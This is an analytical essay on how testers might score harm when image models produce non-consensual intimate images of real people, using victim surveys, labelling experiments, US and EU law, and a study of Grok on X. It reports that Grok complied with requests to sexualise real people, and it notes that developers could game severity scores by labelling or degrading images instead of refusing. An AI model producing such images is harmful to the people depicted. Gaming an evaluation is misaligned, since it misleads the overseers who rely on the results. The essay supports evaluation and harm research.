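In other accounts, the harm didn't depend on anyone being fooled. Poppy knew that the images of her were fake, but she felt violated, exposed and betrayed. The perpetrators often described what they did as entertainment. One called it "just a bit of banter", and another had assumed the images would never get back to the woman. Friends who share a fake as a joke presumably know it is fake, so any harm they cause the woman mostly doesn't depend on deception.

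Poppy described seeing "something of me that wasn't me", and Flynn and colleagues argue that a close likeness blurs the boundary between a person and her image. If so, realism could increase h as well as P, because a convincing picture may disturb the person in it even though she knows it is false.

The interviews can't show how large these effects are. Flynn and colleagues compared their findings with earlier literature rather than interviewing a matching group of victims of authentic images. They also didn't rate how realistic each image was, so the study can't test whether people depicted in cruder images fared better. The sample was a small group of volunteers, and the researchers warn against drawing causal conclusions from it. The images also date from June 2024 or earlier, when tools were less capable.

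### What young people think makes a fake harmful

Some young people connect the harm of deepfake nudes with their realism. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 84 per cent said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Those who saw harm most often cited the emotional and psychological impact (31 per cent), damage to reputation (30 per cent) and viewers' inability to tell that the image is fake (25 per cent).

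The remaining 16 per cent thought the images were harmless or that the harm depended on the situation. When Thorn asked this group what would make them more likely to see harm, the most common answer, at 40 per cent, was viewers believing the image was real. About a third chose the image being impossible to remove from the internet, and 29 per cent chose it being shared.

Roughly 27 per cent of all respondents explicitly connected the harm with viewers being fooled. They made up 25 per cent of the larger group (21 per cent of everyone surveyed) and 40 per cent of the smaller group (about 6 per cent). The true total may be higher, since some of those who mentioned reputation probably meant this too. Even so, many respondents saw harm without giving this reason.

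Respondents disagreed in their comments. A 16-year-old girl wrote that once everyone knows an image is a deepfake, "all feelings of panic and fear are gone". A 19-year-old woman thought deepfakes affected people in the same way as ordinary leaked nudes. Only 6 per cent of respondents said that someone had made such an image of them, so most were judging a harm they had not reported experiencing.

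### What happens when viewers know the image is fake

Researchers can partly test the 16-year-old's claim by telling viewers that a video is fake and seeing what changes. Kugler and Pace (2021) did this in *Deepfake Privacy* with a representative sample of US adults. Participants considered non-consensual pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional, although the same label made non-pornographic deepfakes seem substantially less wrong.

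The second result makes the first more convincing, because if the label had changed nothing in either case, participants might have overlooked it. They seem to have treated deception as a large part of what was wrong with a fake speech or a fake scene of drug use, but not with a fake sexual video. In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing authentic images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

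These results are onlookers' judgements of wrongness, which isn't the same as harm. A person can think a labelled video is just as wrong as an unlabelled one while accepting that the victim is more likely to lose her job over the unlabelled one. The results support the consent view, under which a label is no excuse, better than they support any particular value for h.

More recent experiments have measured how a label affects viewers' beliefs about the person shown. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 participants in total. None involved sexual content. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, though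 in some of those cases the video was real.

The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Warning that this video was fake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe confession, face-swapped fake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe confession, real recording | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Meat-eating confession, AI-generated fake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
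| Meat-eating confession, real recording | 83.3% | 78.9% |

Without a warning, viewers relied on the fakes about as much as on the real recordings. A warning reduced the fakes' influence, but much of it remained. On a guilt scale from −3 to 3, a control group that saw the bribe video with the incriminating words obscured gave an average rating of −0.29. The fake video raised this to 2.14 without a warning and to 0.62 with one, so the warning removed about 63 per cent of the video's effect.

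Some of those participants may not have believed the warning. But even among those who accepted that the video was fake, 45 to 54 per cent in each experiment still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. In the first experiment, participants who saw the fake with a warning also rated the official as less suitable for a public job than the control group did. An employer might react the same way to an intimate image he knows is fake.

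Clark and Lewandowsky caution that participants may have treated a fake confession as part of the story, because the official and the influencer were invented. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two larger experiments with 1,250 British adults each, but these also used a fictional case. In the video, a synthetic witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt without removing it. Even a warning combined with a voiceover saying the witness had fraud convictions only roughly halved the effect.

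*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. In its experiment, 204 participants watched labelled videos of President Biden and later correctly recalled 93.8 per cent of the deepfakes as fake. This is consistent with the other experiments, since viewers can remember that a video is fake and still let it affect their opinion of the person.

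How far this applies to intimate images is uncertain. Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers keep relying on a discredited accusation because rejecting it leaves an event unexplained. For example, if a politician didn't cause a crash, viewers no longer know who did. Dismissing a nude as fake leaves no event unexplained, so a label might work better for these images. But even if everyone believed the label, it wouldn't undo the embarrassment of colleagues having seen the picture.

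### Realism in the Take It Down Act

US federal law makes realism a condition of the offence. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, subject to several conditions, to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without consent. A digital forgery is an intimate image that is made or altered with software and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one.

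The definition leaves out crude images, such as a woman's face pasted onto a nude body with mismatched skin and lighting, because a reasonable person can see that they aren't authentic. It also leaves out an explicit cartoon of her, even if her colleagues easily recognise her. The English creation offence has a lower threshold, because the image only has to appear to be a photograph or film.

Labels are a harder case because the definition doesn't mention them. If a convincing nude has "AI-generated" printed across it, a court could decide that the picture "as a whole" includes the words, so a reasonable person can distinguish it from an authentic photograph. The court could also decide that the test concerns only how the body and face look. A caption beside the picture is probably a weaker defence than words printed on it, since the caption isn't part of the image.

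When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and Congress listed psychological harm alongside financial and reputational harm. A crude image that fools no one can still humiliate someone and cause psychological harm without meeting the definition of a digital forgery.

The maximum penalties set by Congress give a rough ranking of severity. Publishing an intimate image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, whether the image is authentic or forged. Threatening to publish one carries up to two years if the image is authentic and up to 18 months if it is forged.

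The Act's separate duty on platforms to remove reported images may have a different scope, because that part of the Act refers to "intimate visual depictions", not "digital forgery". The Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), explains that courts could decide that platforms need to remove only authentic images, or that the term includes forgeries because Congress defined a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. On the second reading, victims could arguably have crude images removed too, because the realism test appears only in the definition of a forgery.

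If a company used the criminal definition to decide which outputs count as failures, and a court accepted that a printed label takes an image outside that definition, a model that labeled every image would have a failure rate of zero. It would still produce nude images of real people on request, and Kugler and Pace's participants would not have considered those images less wrong because of the label.

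### Whether realism still separates models

Realism is of little use for comparing current image models, because most can produce photorealistic output and people are poor at recognizing it as fake. The research review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites evidence that people do no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and that they overestimate their ability to do so. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, which used a video they made in 2024, viewers who received no warning relied on the AI-generated confession as much as on the real one.

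Suppose, for illustration, that h is 3 and b is 4 in the formula. Expected harm per image would be 3.4 for a crude older tool whose images convinced 10 per cent of viewers and 6.6, nearly twice as much, for a newer one that convinced 90 per cent. But two current models that convinced 85 and 95 per cent of viewers would score 6.4 and 6.8, a difference of about 6 per cent. Producing 10 per cent more of these images would increase total expected harm by more than that.

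Realism still varies sometimes, because a user may ask for a drawing or a cartoon, and some small models produce visible errors, especially in video. Flaws may also matter more when viewers have a reason to look for them. In the table above, warned viewers relied less on the fakes than on the real recordings, although the researchers did not set out to test that difference and each group had fewer than 60 people. Many of those who recognised a fake cited visual defects.

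The same image can also convince one viewer and not another. Spearing and colleagues found that British participants were more suspicious of a synthetic witness with a British accent than of one with an Indian accent, possibly because they noticed errors more easily in familiar speech. Someone who knows a woman well might notice a missing scar that an employer who has met her once would miss. Where the image appears also matters. Taylor's manager saw the images on what looked like her own page, which may have persuaded him more than the quality of the pictures did. A tester who rates realism in a laboratory doesn't account for what viewers know about the person or where they see the image.

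Public awareness of deepfakes could lower P even as images improve. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced the fake bribe video's average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, although it did not make participants more likely to call the video fake. People may become more cautious about all video. That caution would help victims of synthetic images, and perhaps victims of authentic ones, who could more plausibly deny that a leaked picture was real. But it would not protect victims from humiliation by people who never believed the picture was real.

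If a test discounts crude images, a developer could improve its severity score by making sexual images of real people look slightly worse instead of refusing to produce them. A better approach for now is to record whether each failure is photorealistic and report the two groups separately, with equal weight. Companies can then check for problems with cartoons of real people that an average could hide.

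### A study that could settle the weight

Researchers have paid more attention to whether viewers can detect fakes than to the people in them. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 articles, found little research on victims' experience, and urged the field to move beyond credibility and detection.

The most useful study would survey adult victims of synthetic intimate images and record how realistic each image was, who saw it, whether any of them believed it was real, and what happened to the victim afterwards. Victims' ratings of realism might reflect their distress, so trained staff at a support service should rate the images independently, with the victims' consent. The researchers could then compare outcomes for victims of crude and convincing images that reached similar audiences.

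If victims of crude images fared as badly as victims of realistic ones, testers would have good reason to give realism no weight. If they fared better, the next step would be to control for whether viewers believed the images were real. If the difference then disappears, realism matters because it deceives people, and testers could give less weight to images that nobody is likely to believe. If the difference remains, a convincing likeness probably hurts the person depicted even when nobody else is fooled.

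Such a study would have to be large, because few recent images are crude. By the rule of thumb used for the survey of explicit pictures, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 178 people in each of two equal groups. If only one image in ten is crude, the study needs about 990 victims, 99 of them depicted in crude images. Flynn and colleagues cite estimates that between 1.8 and 14.1 per cent of adults have been victims, so researchers recruiting from the general population would have to screen roughly 7,000 to 55,000 people. Recruiting through support services would be cheaper but would probably miss people who were less affected.

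An experiment could measure part of b much sooner. Researchers could ask hiring managers to rate job applications that are identical except that some include a written note saying an intimate image of the applicant is circulating. The note would describe the image as authentic, a convincing fake or an obvious fake, so no participant would need to see a sexual picture. Comparing ratings across the three descriptions would show how much believing the image is authentic harms a victim's job prospects.

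That design resembles Eaton et al. (2025), which studied how a victim's gender and race affect perceptions of deepfake abuse in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. According to Flynn and colleagues, participants judged male victims less harmed than female victims, and Black women less harmed than Asian or white women. Onlookers' ratings of harm therefore partly reflect their assumptions about the victim. The hiring experiment would avoid some of this bias by measuring how managers would treat an applicant, but only victims can report how much the humiliation hurts.

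## Does harm depend on who sees the image?

An employer can't reject an applicant over an intimate image he doesn't know about, but the applicant can still suffer from knowing that it exists or fearing that it will spread. A service that returns images privately should score much better than one that posts them publicly if distribution causes most of the harm, but about the same if creation does. The best evidence comes from two surveys of the same American panel, and their results seem at first to conflict.

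### Lasting worry and public posting

Between June and August 2022, Finkelhor and colleagues went back to panel members who had reported image abuse in the first survey. They invited 357 people, and 154 gave usable answers about 189 incidents from before they turned 18. In most incidents, someone had taken a picture without consent or shared one that the victim had made. In the other 30 per cent, a young person had given a picture to an adult or exchanged it for money.

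Respondents rated how concerned they currently were that friends, a romantic partner or an employer might learn about the pictures, and how concerned they were about meeting people who had seen them. The researchers counted concern as high if a respondent was somewhat or very concerned about any of the four, which was true in 26 per cent of incidents. Each concern on its own was high in 22 or 23 per cent, so people who worried about one audience mostly worried about the others too.

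Concern depended heavily on whether respondents believed someone had posted the pictures publicly online. The intervals in the table are rough calculations from the published standard errors.

| Had anyone posted the pictures publicly? | Incidents | High concern now | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, the respondent knew of it | 19 | 86% | 66–100% |
| The respondent thought so | 10 | 53% | 14–92% |
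| The respondent didn't know | 76 | 18% | 8–28% |
| No | 83 | 7% | 1–13% |

Ten incidents are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the 53 per cent figure. The contrast between 86 and 7 per cent is more reliable, because the difference of 79 percentage points has a margin of error of about 21 points, even with only 19 incidents in one group.

Time since the event was the only other feature with a statistically significant link to concern. Among the 105 incidents in which respondents weren't confident that the pictures had stayed offline, concern was high in 73 per cent of those from the previous three years and 29 per cent of older ones. This is weak evidence that worry fades, because only 14 incidents were that recent, and concern was high in 89 per cent of the eight oldest, from 13 to 15 years earlier. Age may also explain part of the difference. All the victims were minors at the time,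 so anyone describing an incident from the past three years was at most about 21, and may have worried more because they were just starting to look for jobs and partners.

Finkelhor and colleagues cite a Canadian study of 150 survivors in which about two thirds worried about exposure. The study recruited participants through organisations that support victims. People with more serious worries are presumably more likely to contact such organisations, so the proportion may be lower among survivors in general.

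The 86 per cent figure doesn't isolate the effect of other people seeing an image. The question concerned public places where anyone might find the pictures, so a picture that went round a school by text message could count as "not posted". The answers also reflect what respondents believed, so some pictures in the bottom row may be online without the victim's knowledge. Some respondents may have found their pictures only because they were already worried enough to search. Worry about exposure is also almost bound to rise with exposure. A victim who feels violated by a picture's existence but is confident it will stay hidden would count as having low concern. Finkelhor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their measure or shown that this kind of worry is related to trauma.

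### Distress at the time

In the first survey, by contrast, distress at the time was about as high when someone took or made an image without consent (0.83) as when someone shared one (0.71). The answers that Finkelhor and colleagues published for each emotion differed somewhat. Victims said they had not felt angry at all in 17 per cent of the taking episodes and 8 per cent of the sharing episodes. They said they had not felt alone at all in 13 per cent of the taking episodes and 25 per cent of the sharing episodes.

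With 62 episodes of taking and 131 of sharing, the difference of 0.12 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so sharing could have been anywhere from about 0.4 points less upsetting than taking to 0.2 points more. The perpetrator may also have gone on to share some of the images in the taking group, so that group doesn't reliably isolate creation without sharing.

The two surveys measured different outcomes, so their findings are compatible. The first covered how people felt when the abuse happened, and the follow-up covered what they still worried about years later. An image can be just as upsetting at the time whether or not it spreads, but cause much more lasting worry if it does. Some of the distress people felt when someone took a picture may also have been fear of what might happen next.

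How much weight distribution deserves therefore depends on how much lasting worry counts. Suppose a tester gives distress at the time a value of 10, whether or not anyone posts the image, and gives lasting high concern a value of v. Then

harm = 10 + v × P,

where P is the probability of high concern, 0.86 for a posted image and 0.07 for an image that stays offline. If v is 0, the two are equally bad. If v is 5, the posted image is about 1.4 times as bad (14.3 against 10.4), and if v is 20 it is 2.4 times as bad (27.2 against 11.4). The surveys help with P but can't supply v, which is a judgement about how bad years of worry are compared with distress at the time. The calculation also assumes that the victim knows about the image.

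### A victim who never learns of the image

Surveys of victims can't measure harm to people who don't know they are victims. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) warns that many people depicted in deepfakes may not know about them. Someone who makes an image for sexual gratification or to practise with the software has little reason to tell the person depicted, and closed online groups may share it without that person finding out.

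Their own figures give some idea of the size of the gap. They surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. 1.2 per cent said someone had made a pornographic deepfake video of them, and 1.3 per cent said someone had posted or sent one. A video has to be made before it can be shared, so at least as many people must have had a video made of them as had one shared. Either makers share almost all their videos, or victims mostly learn about the ones that are shared.

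The perpetrators' answers fit the second explanation better. One per cent of respondents admitted making such a video and 0.7 per cent admitted posting, sending or sharing one, so at least three in ten makers had apparently not shared anything. This is weak evidence, because the margins of error overlap and people may be readier to admit making a video than sharing it. In Australia, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten perpetrators for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025). All ten had both made and shared images, but ten volunteers can't show how common private use is.

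A score based on consequences depends heavily on the proportion of images that stay private. The earlier value of 5 for an underwear edit was based on the assumption that 90 per cent of such images never reach anyone but the maker. If only 30 per cent stayed private and the rest spread in the same pattern as before, the value would be 35.

### A victim who learns of it but knows of no spread

A Minnesota case may show how discovering such images can affect someone even if they were never shared, but accounts conflict on whether these were. Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that in 2024 Molly Kelley learned that a close family friend had used a website to make sexual deepfakes of about 80 women he knew, including her. According to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026), the man kept the images only on his computer and gave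 no sign that he intended to share them, so the state's distribution laws didn't apply. However, *minnesota legislature passes bill to ban nudification apps*, from RAINN, an American organisation that works against sexual violence, describes the images as distributed.

Kelley stopped going to work in person after the discovery, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota Senate bill targets websites where users create 'deepfake' porn videos* (2025). She told Hoggard, in *Nudification ban*, that it was like having "a shadow version of yourself out there". This suggests she felt exposed whether or not anyone else had seen the images. She also campaigned for a change in the law, so her experience may not be typical of the 80 women, but a scale that scored her case as zero would be hard to defend.

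A victim like Kelley, who finds an image on someone else's laptop, often can't know where else it has gone. Her situation is closer to that of respondents in the 2022 follow-up who didn't know whether anyone had posted the pictures. Concern was high in 18 per cent of their incidents, compared with 7 per cent of incidents where respondents believed that nobody had posted them.

The Minnesota Legislature set a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use of the technology, whether or not anyone distributes an image.

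### A victim of threats

A threat to share an intimate image can cause serious harm even if nobody except the victim sees the image. In the 2021 survey, threats to share images upset victims about as much as taking or sharing them did, and none of the people threatened said they had felt fully able to trust others. Finkelhor and colleagues also compared the 51 episodes in which the perpetrator carried out a threat with all other episodes, and found means of 0.57 and −0.07. In the regression, carrying out a threat added only 0.1, which was not significant. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

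Some interviews suggest that distribution makes the harm worse. The review *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Associated Factors* summarises a study of 27 Nigerian women. Those who had been threatened described fear, broken trust and self-blame, while those whose images had spread described depression and suicidal thoughts. However, the woman who told McGlynn and colleagues about an overdose knew only of threats. A threat can evidently be as harmful as distribution, although the typical threat may not be.

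Threats may also be more common than actual sharing. In *Prevalence and risk factors for nonconsensual distribution of intimate images*, a survey of young Italian adults, 6.8 per cent said someone had threatened to spread their sexual images, and 3.3 per cent said someone had shared them.

With image models, a perpetrator no longer needs to have an intimate picture of someone to threaten them. Eight of the 15 victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed had received threats to create one. A friend told one woman, Zara, that he could edit a photograph of her, send it to others and say it came from her. Four victims said they were blackmailed for money after meeting someone online. One of them, Lincoln, had sent no sexual picture. After he refused to pay, the blackmailer sent a fake one to at least one of his friends.

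A tester who assigns zero harm to every image that stays with its maker and the victim therefore misses blackmail. No score based on outputs can capture a threat like the one Zara received, because the threat works even if the man never makes the image. It depends on her belief that he could, and a model that reliably refuses such requests would make that belief less plausible.

The Australian interviews can't show which of these situations hurts most. The 15 victims reported 32 experiences between them across four categories (creation, sharing, threats to create and threats to share), so most had experienced more than one. Most learned about the images from the perpetrator, friends or relatives, so the study also provides little evidence about images nobody mentions to the victim.

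### What the public thinks of making and sharing

Opinion surveys compare making images with sharing them more directly, though they measure attitudes, not what happens to victims. *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of the survey that Redmiles and colleagues described to NIST. In it, 315 Americans imagined AI-made videos of themselves. Each respondent judged three of 18 situations, which differed in what the video showed, who had made it and why.

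In the median situation, about 90 per cent of respondents found making the video unacceptable, and 94 per cent found sharing it unacceptable. The difference looks small partly because some situations were innocuous, such as a partner making a video of the respondent playing a sport, and partly because nearly everyone already disapproved of making the video. On the full five-point scale, the estimated odds of a more favourable rating were 53 per cent lower for private sharing than for making, and 74 per cent lower for public sharing. When the video showed a sexual act, 82 per cent found making it unacceptable even in the mildest case, where an intimate partner made it for their own sexual pleasure. One respondent accepted that case "as long as it doesn't get shared".

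Umbach and colleagues asked respondents in the ten countries to rate various acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). The average for every act was above zero in every country. Sharing a pornographic deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one. The researchers didn't report a test of sharing against making, but their other comparisons point to an answer:

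- Posting a real intimate image without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake.
- Filming or photographing someone without consent scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake.

Respondents therefore judged fake images more leniently than real ones, and the difference was about twice as large for making an image as for sharing it. They must have rated sharing a deepfake as worse than making one, unless they considered taking a real image at least 0.29 points worse than posting one.

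Both surveys support a scale that assigns some severity to every image made without consent and more if the image is distributed. The surveys are a poor source of exact weights, because public opinion can differ from what victims describe. Only about 53 per cent of Brigham and colleagues' respondents objected to someone seeking out the video in the median situation, and viewing received the lowest ratings in the ten-country survey. But many of the victims McGlynn and colleagues interviewed experienced each new viewing as a repeat of the abuse.

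### Scoring distribution as a property of the product

Testers can't know who will eventually receive an image, but they can check how a service handles its output without generating a sexual image. For example, a tester can request a picture of a clothed, consenting adult and check where it appears, who can download it and how long it stays up after a complaint.

| Property | What to check | Why it matters |
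|---|---|---|
| Public posting | Whether anyone besides the user can see the output by default | Victims worry far more about images they know are public |
| Link to a name | Whether the output appears beside the person's name, account or original photograph | People who know her are more likely to come across it |
| Copying | Whether other people can save, forward or search for the output | Copies survive when the original disappears |
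| Bulk production | How many images one account can make, how quickly and at what cost | One user can target many people |
| Removal | How long the service takes to act on a report | Worry is lower when victims believe an image is offline |

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* describes how Grok's public replies on X combined the first two properties, because the image could appear directly under the depicted person's own post. The paper also cites an audit in which X quickly removed images that researchers reported for copyright infringement, but in three weeks removed none of those they reported as non-consensual nudity.

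Limits on bulk production can matter as much as a lower failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 2 per cent of requests and a user wants an image of each of 80 women, as in the Minnesota case. He would need 4,000 requests on average. That would take a little over an hour at one request per second, but 200 days with a limit of 20 requests a day, which gives the company time to notice.

Private output still shouldn't score zero, because users can easily share images elsewhere. Flynn and colleagues found that perpetrators mostly sent images through messaging services such as WhatsApp, to the victim, her friends and family, or the perpetrators' own friends. One man circulated images of a female employee he had been in a relationship with in workplace groups and in a group that included her adult daughter. Another printed his images on T-shirts. Such audiences may be tiny compared with a public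 website's, but they can include the people whose opinion matters most to the victim, which a view count doesn't measure.

Testers still have to combine these properties with the failure rate. Consider two hypothetical services that receive the same number of requests for sexual images of real adults who haven't consented. Service J fails on 2 per cent and returns the images privately. Service K fails on 1 per cent and posts them publicly. The services do equal harm if a public image is twice as bad as a private one. In the earlier formula, this happens when v is about 14, so lasting worry must count for about 1.4 times as much as distress at the time. If some of the people depicted by Service J never learn of their images, and the tester counts only harms that victims feel, Service K becomes worse at a lower value of v.

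Since nobody has measured v, a tester should report the failure rate and the distribution properties separately. A company can see from these that Service J needs better refusals and that Service K should stop posting images automatically, without agreeing on a single number. It can also compare versions of one service. If an update leaves the failure rate unchanged but makes private output public, the service has become more dangerous under any positive weight for distribution.

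When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer can't control posting, limit requests or remove an image after a complaint. Testers should assume that users can copy and produce images without limit, and should report later distribution as unknown.

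## Does it matter whether the person can be identified?

An intimate image can cost a woman her job only if her employer connects it with her. He might see her name beside it, know her face, or recognise the tattoo on her arm. Identifiability therefore depends on the viewer and on any text around the image, as well as on the picture itself. It has roughly five degrees:

| Degree | Example | Who can connect the image with her |
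|---|---|---|
| Named | Her name or account appears beside the image | Anyone who sees it or searches for her |
| Recognisable by strangers | An unnamed picture of a famous actress | Much of the public |
| Recognisable only by acquaintances | A faceless picture that shows a private person's tattoo or kitchen | Friends, family and colleagues |
| Recognisable only to herself | An edit of her holiday photograph with another woman's face | She and the maker |
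| Not a real person | An invented adult | Nobody |

When an intimate image is published with a person's name, people can find it by searching for that name. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They counted 50 members, 46 of them women, as depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Twenty-two were pictured on pages that had a link to an image-altering tool beside their biography or portrait. Such a page marks someone as a target even if nobody has made a sexual image of them yet. The search couldn't find images published without a name, so more than eight members may be depicted.

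An image can also move from one degree of identifiability to another. Suppose someone sends a faceless picture of a woman to 30 of her colleagues, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of recognising her tattoo. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, and that colleague can tell the rest. Similarly, if a picture of an invented adult has a real woman's name in its caption, her colleagues may believe it shows her.

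### A precondition or a matter of degree

An image can't harm a particular person without some link to that person, and European Union law includes this condition. The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images made without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* (2026) describes the ban as covering intimate images of identifiable people. The images must also be realistic, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026), and companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

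Once there is a link, the importance of identifiability depends on the type of harm. She can lose her job or her reputation only if other people recognise her, but she can feel violated if she alone does. A simple formula captures both:

expected harm = R × (s + a × Q).

R is 1 if the image is linked to a real person and 0 otherwise. The term s is the harm she suffers from recognising herself, whether or not anyone else does, and it assumes she knows about the image. The term a is the extra harm if people who matter to her recognise her, and Q is the probability that they do.

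Suppose s is 3 and a is 10. An image that names the victim and circulates at her workplace scores 13. A faceless image with a 20 per cent chance of being recognised scores 5, an image only she can recognise scores 3, and an image of an invented adult scores 0. I chose these values to illustrate how identifiability can be both a precondition (R) and a matter of degree (Q). Nobody seems to have measured s or a by comparing victims who were more and less recognisable.

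The five degrees aren't a ranking of severity. Millions of people might recognise an actress in a fake picture, but many of them would assume it was fake. Only 50 people might recognise a nurse in one, but they could include her manager and her children.

Under the consent view, all that matters is whether the image involves a real person, so an image is just as much a failure if only the woman depicted can recognise herself in it. The EU ban may be narrower, since a court might not call a woman identifiable if nobody else could connect the picture with her. A tester can usually tell from the request whether a real person is involved. If the user uploaded a photograph of a real person, the output involves that person, even if the model changed her face so much that a grader who saw only the output would think she was invented.

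### When the image shows nobody real

If R is 0, the image can still harm viewers. A man who sends a coworker unwanted explicit pictures is harassing her, whether or not the people in them exist. Children can also come across pornography, and British law requires platforms to protect them from it regardless of who is in the picture. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, in certain circumstances, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could open age-restricted pornographic material. X changed its system after Ofcom raised the concern.

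Intimate images of invented people also raise concerns about accidental lookalikes, the objectification of women, and products meant for schools or offices. A sexual image of an invented child is still an absolute failure.

But an explicit image of an invented adult can be acceptable in some contexts. For an experiment on public attitudes, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed nude images of people who do not exist to adults who had agreed to see one (*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*). This is another reason to score images of invented adults separately, under a rule about audience and product.

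### What Grok produced on X

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* is the largest study of how people use an image model on a public platform. The researchers collected 2,039,067 public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-source model that processes text and images, to flag conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator reviewed all 2,643 flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, so the automated count was 73 per cent too high. The confirmed cases make up 3.05 per cent of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person depicted and may have consented. Excluding those, the rate is 2.94 per cent.

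The model also missed some cases. As a check, three of the researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, and the published recall of about 98 per cent implies roughly one miss among the unflagged ones. There were about 47,400 unflagged conversations in all. If 1 per cent of those were misses, the total would rise by about 470 and the rate to 4 per cent. One miss is too few for a reliable estimate, but the true rate could well be above 3 per cent.

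The confirmed conversations involved 839 users, about 4 per cent of those who asked Grok for an image. Nine of them accounted for 20 per cent of the cases. Blocking repeat offenders could therefore prevent many images, although 669 users had only one confirmed case each.

The researchers also used a language model to sort the requests by type of edit. One conversation could include several types:

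- 60.4 per cent asked for more revealing clothing or more exposed skin.
- 54.1 per cent asked for a sexualised outfit.
- 42.2 per cent asked Grok to remove clothing or otherwise increase nudity.
- 20.2 per cent asked for a different pose or viewing angle.

More than half of the conversations therefore involved no request to remove clothing or increase nudity, and a scale based on nudity would probably rate many of the resulting images as mild.

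About 86 per cent of the conversations targeted one person. Of all the people targeted, 80.9 per cent appeared feminine and 19.1 per cent masculine. The researchers also had Qwen3.5 label each person's public role:

| Public role | Share of people targeted |
|---|---|
| Content creator | 25.1% |
| Celebrity | 23.9% |
| Private individual | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creator | 6.2% |
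| Politician | 5.3% |

These shares are rough, because only 52 per cent of the role labels matched human judgements. The researchers regard the figure for private individuals as conservative, since the model may have put some of them in other categories. But it may also have labelled some content creators as private individuals, so the true share could be higher or lower. Human annotators also often disagreed about public role, with a kappa of only 0.44. They often couldn't tell from a picture and a brief profile whether someone was a private person or made content for a living.

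The study covers only public conversations, so it does not measure private use of Grok. It also began after 14 January, when X introduced technical measures meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, so the 3 per cent rate is the rate that remained after those measures.

### The earlier estimate of 3 million images

The best-known figure comes from the weeks before the study. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The Center analysed 20,000 images with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

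If the sample was random, sampling error would change the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more. The New York Times (2026), in its own deliberately conservative review, estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The drop from 65 per cent to 3 per cent doesn't measure how well X's restrictions worked. The Center counted sexualised images, while the later study counted conversations in which someone explicitly requested an intimate image of a real person. Neither group of researchers applied its method to both periods.

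### The investigations into X

Nearly a year later, none of the main investigations has produced a final decision:

- **European Union.** In January, the Commission began to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, as the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok.
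- **United Kingdom.** Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse. It had not issued a provisional decision by then, but planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
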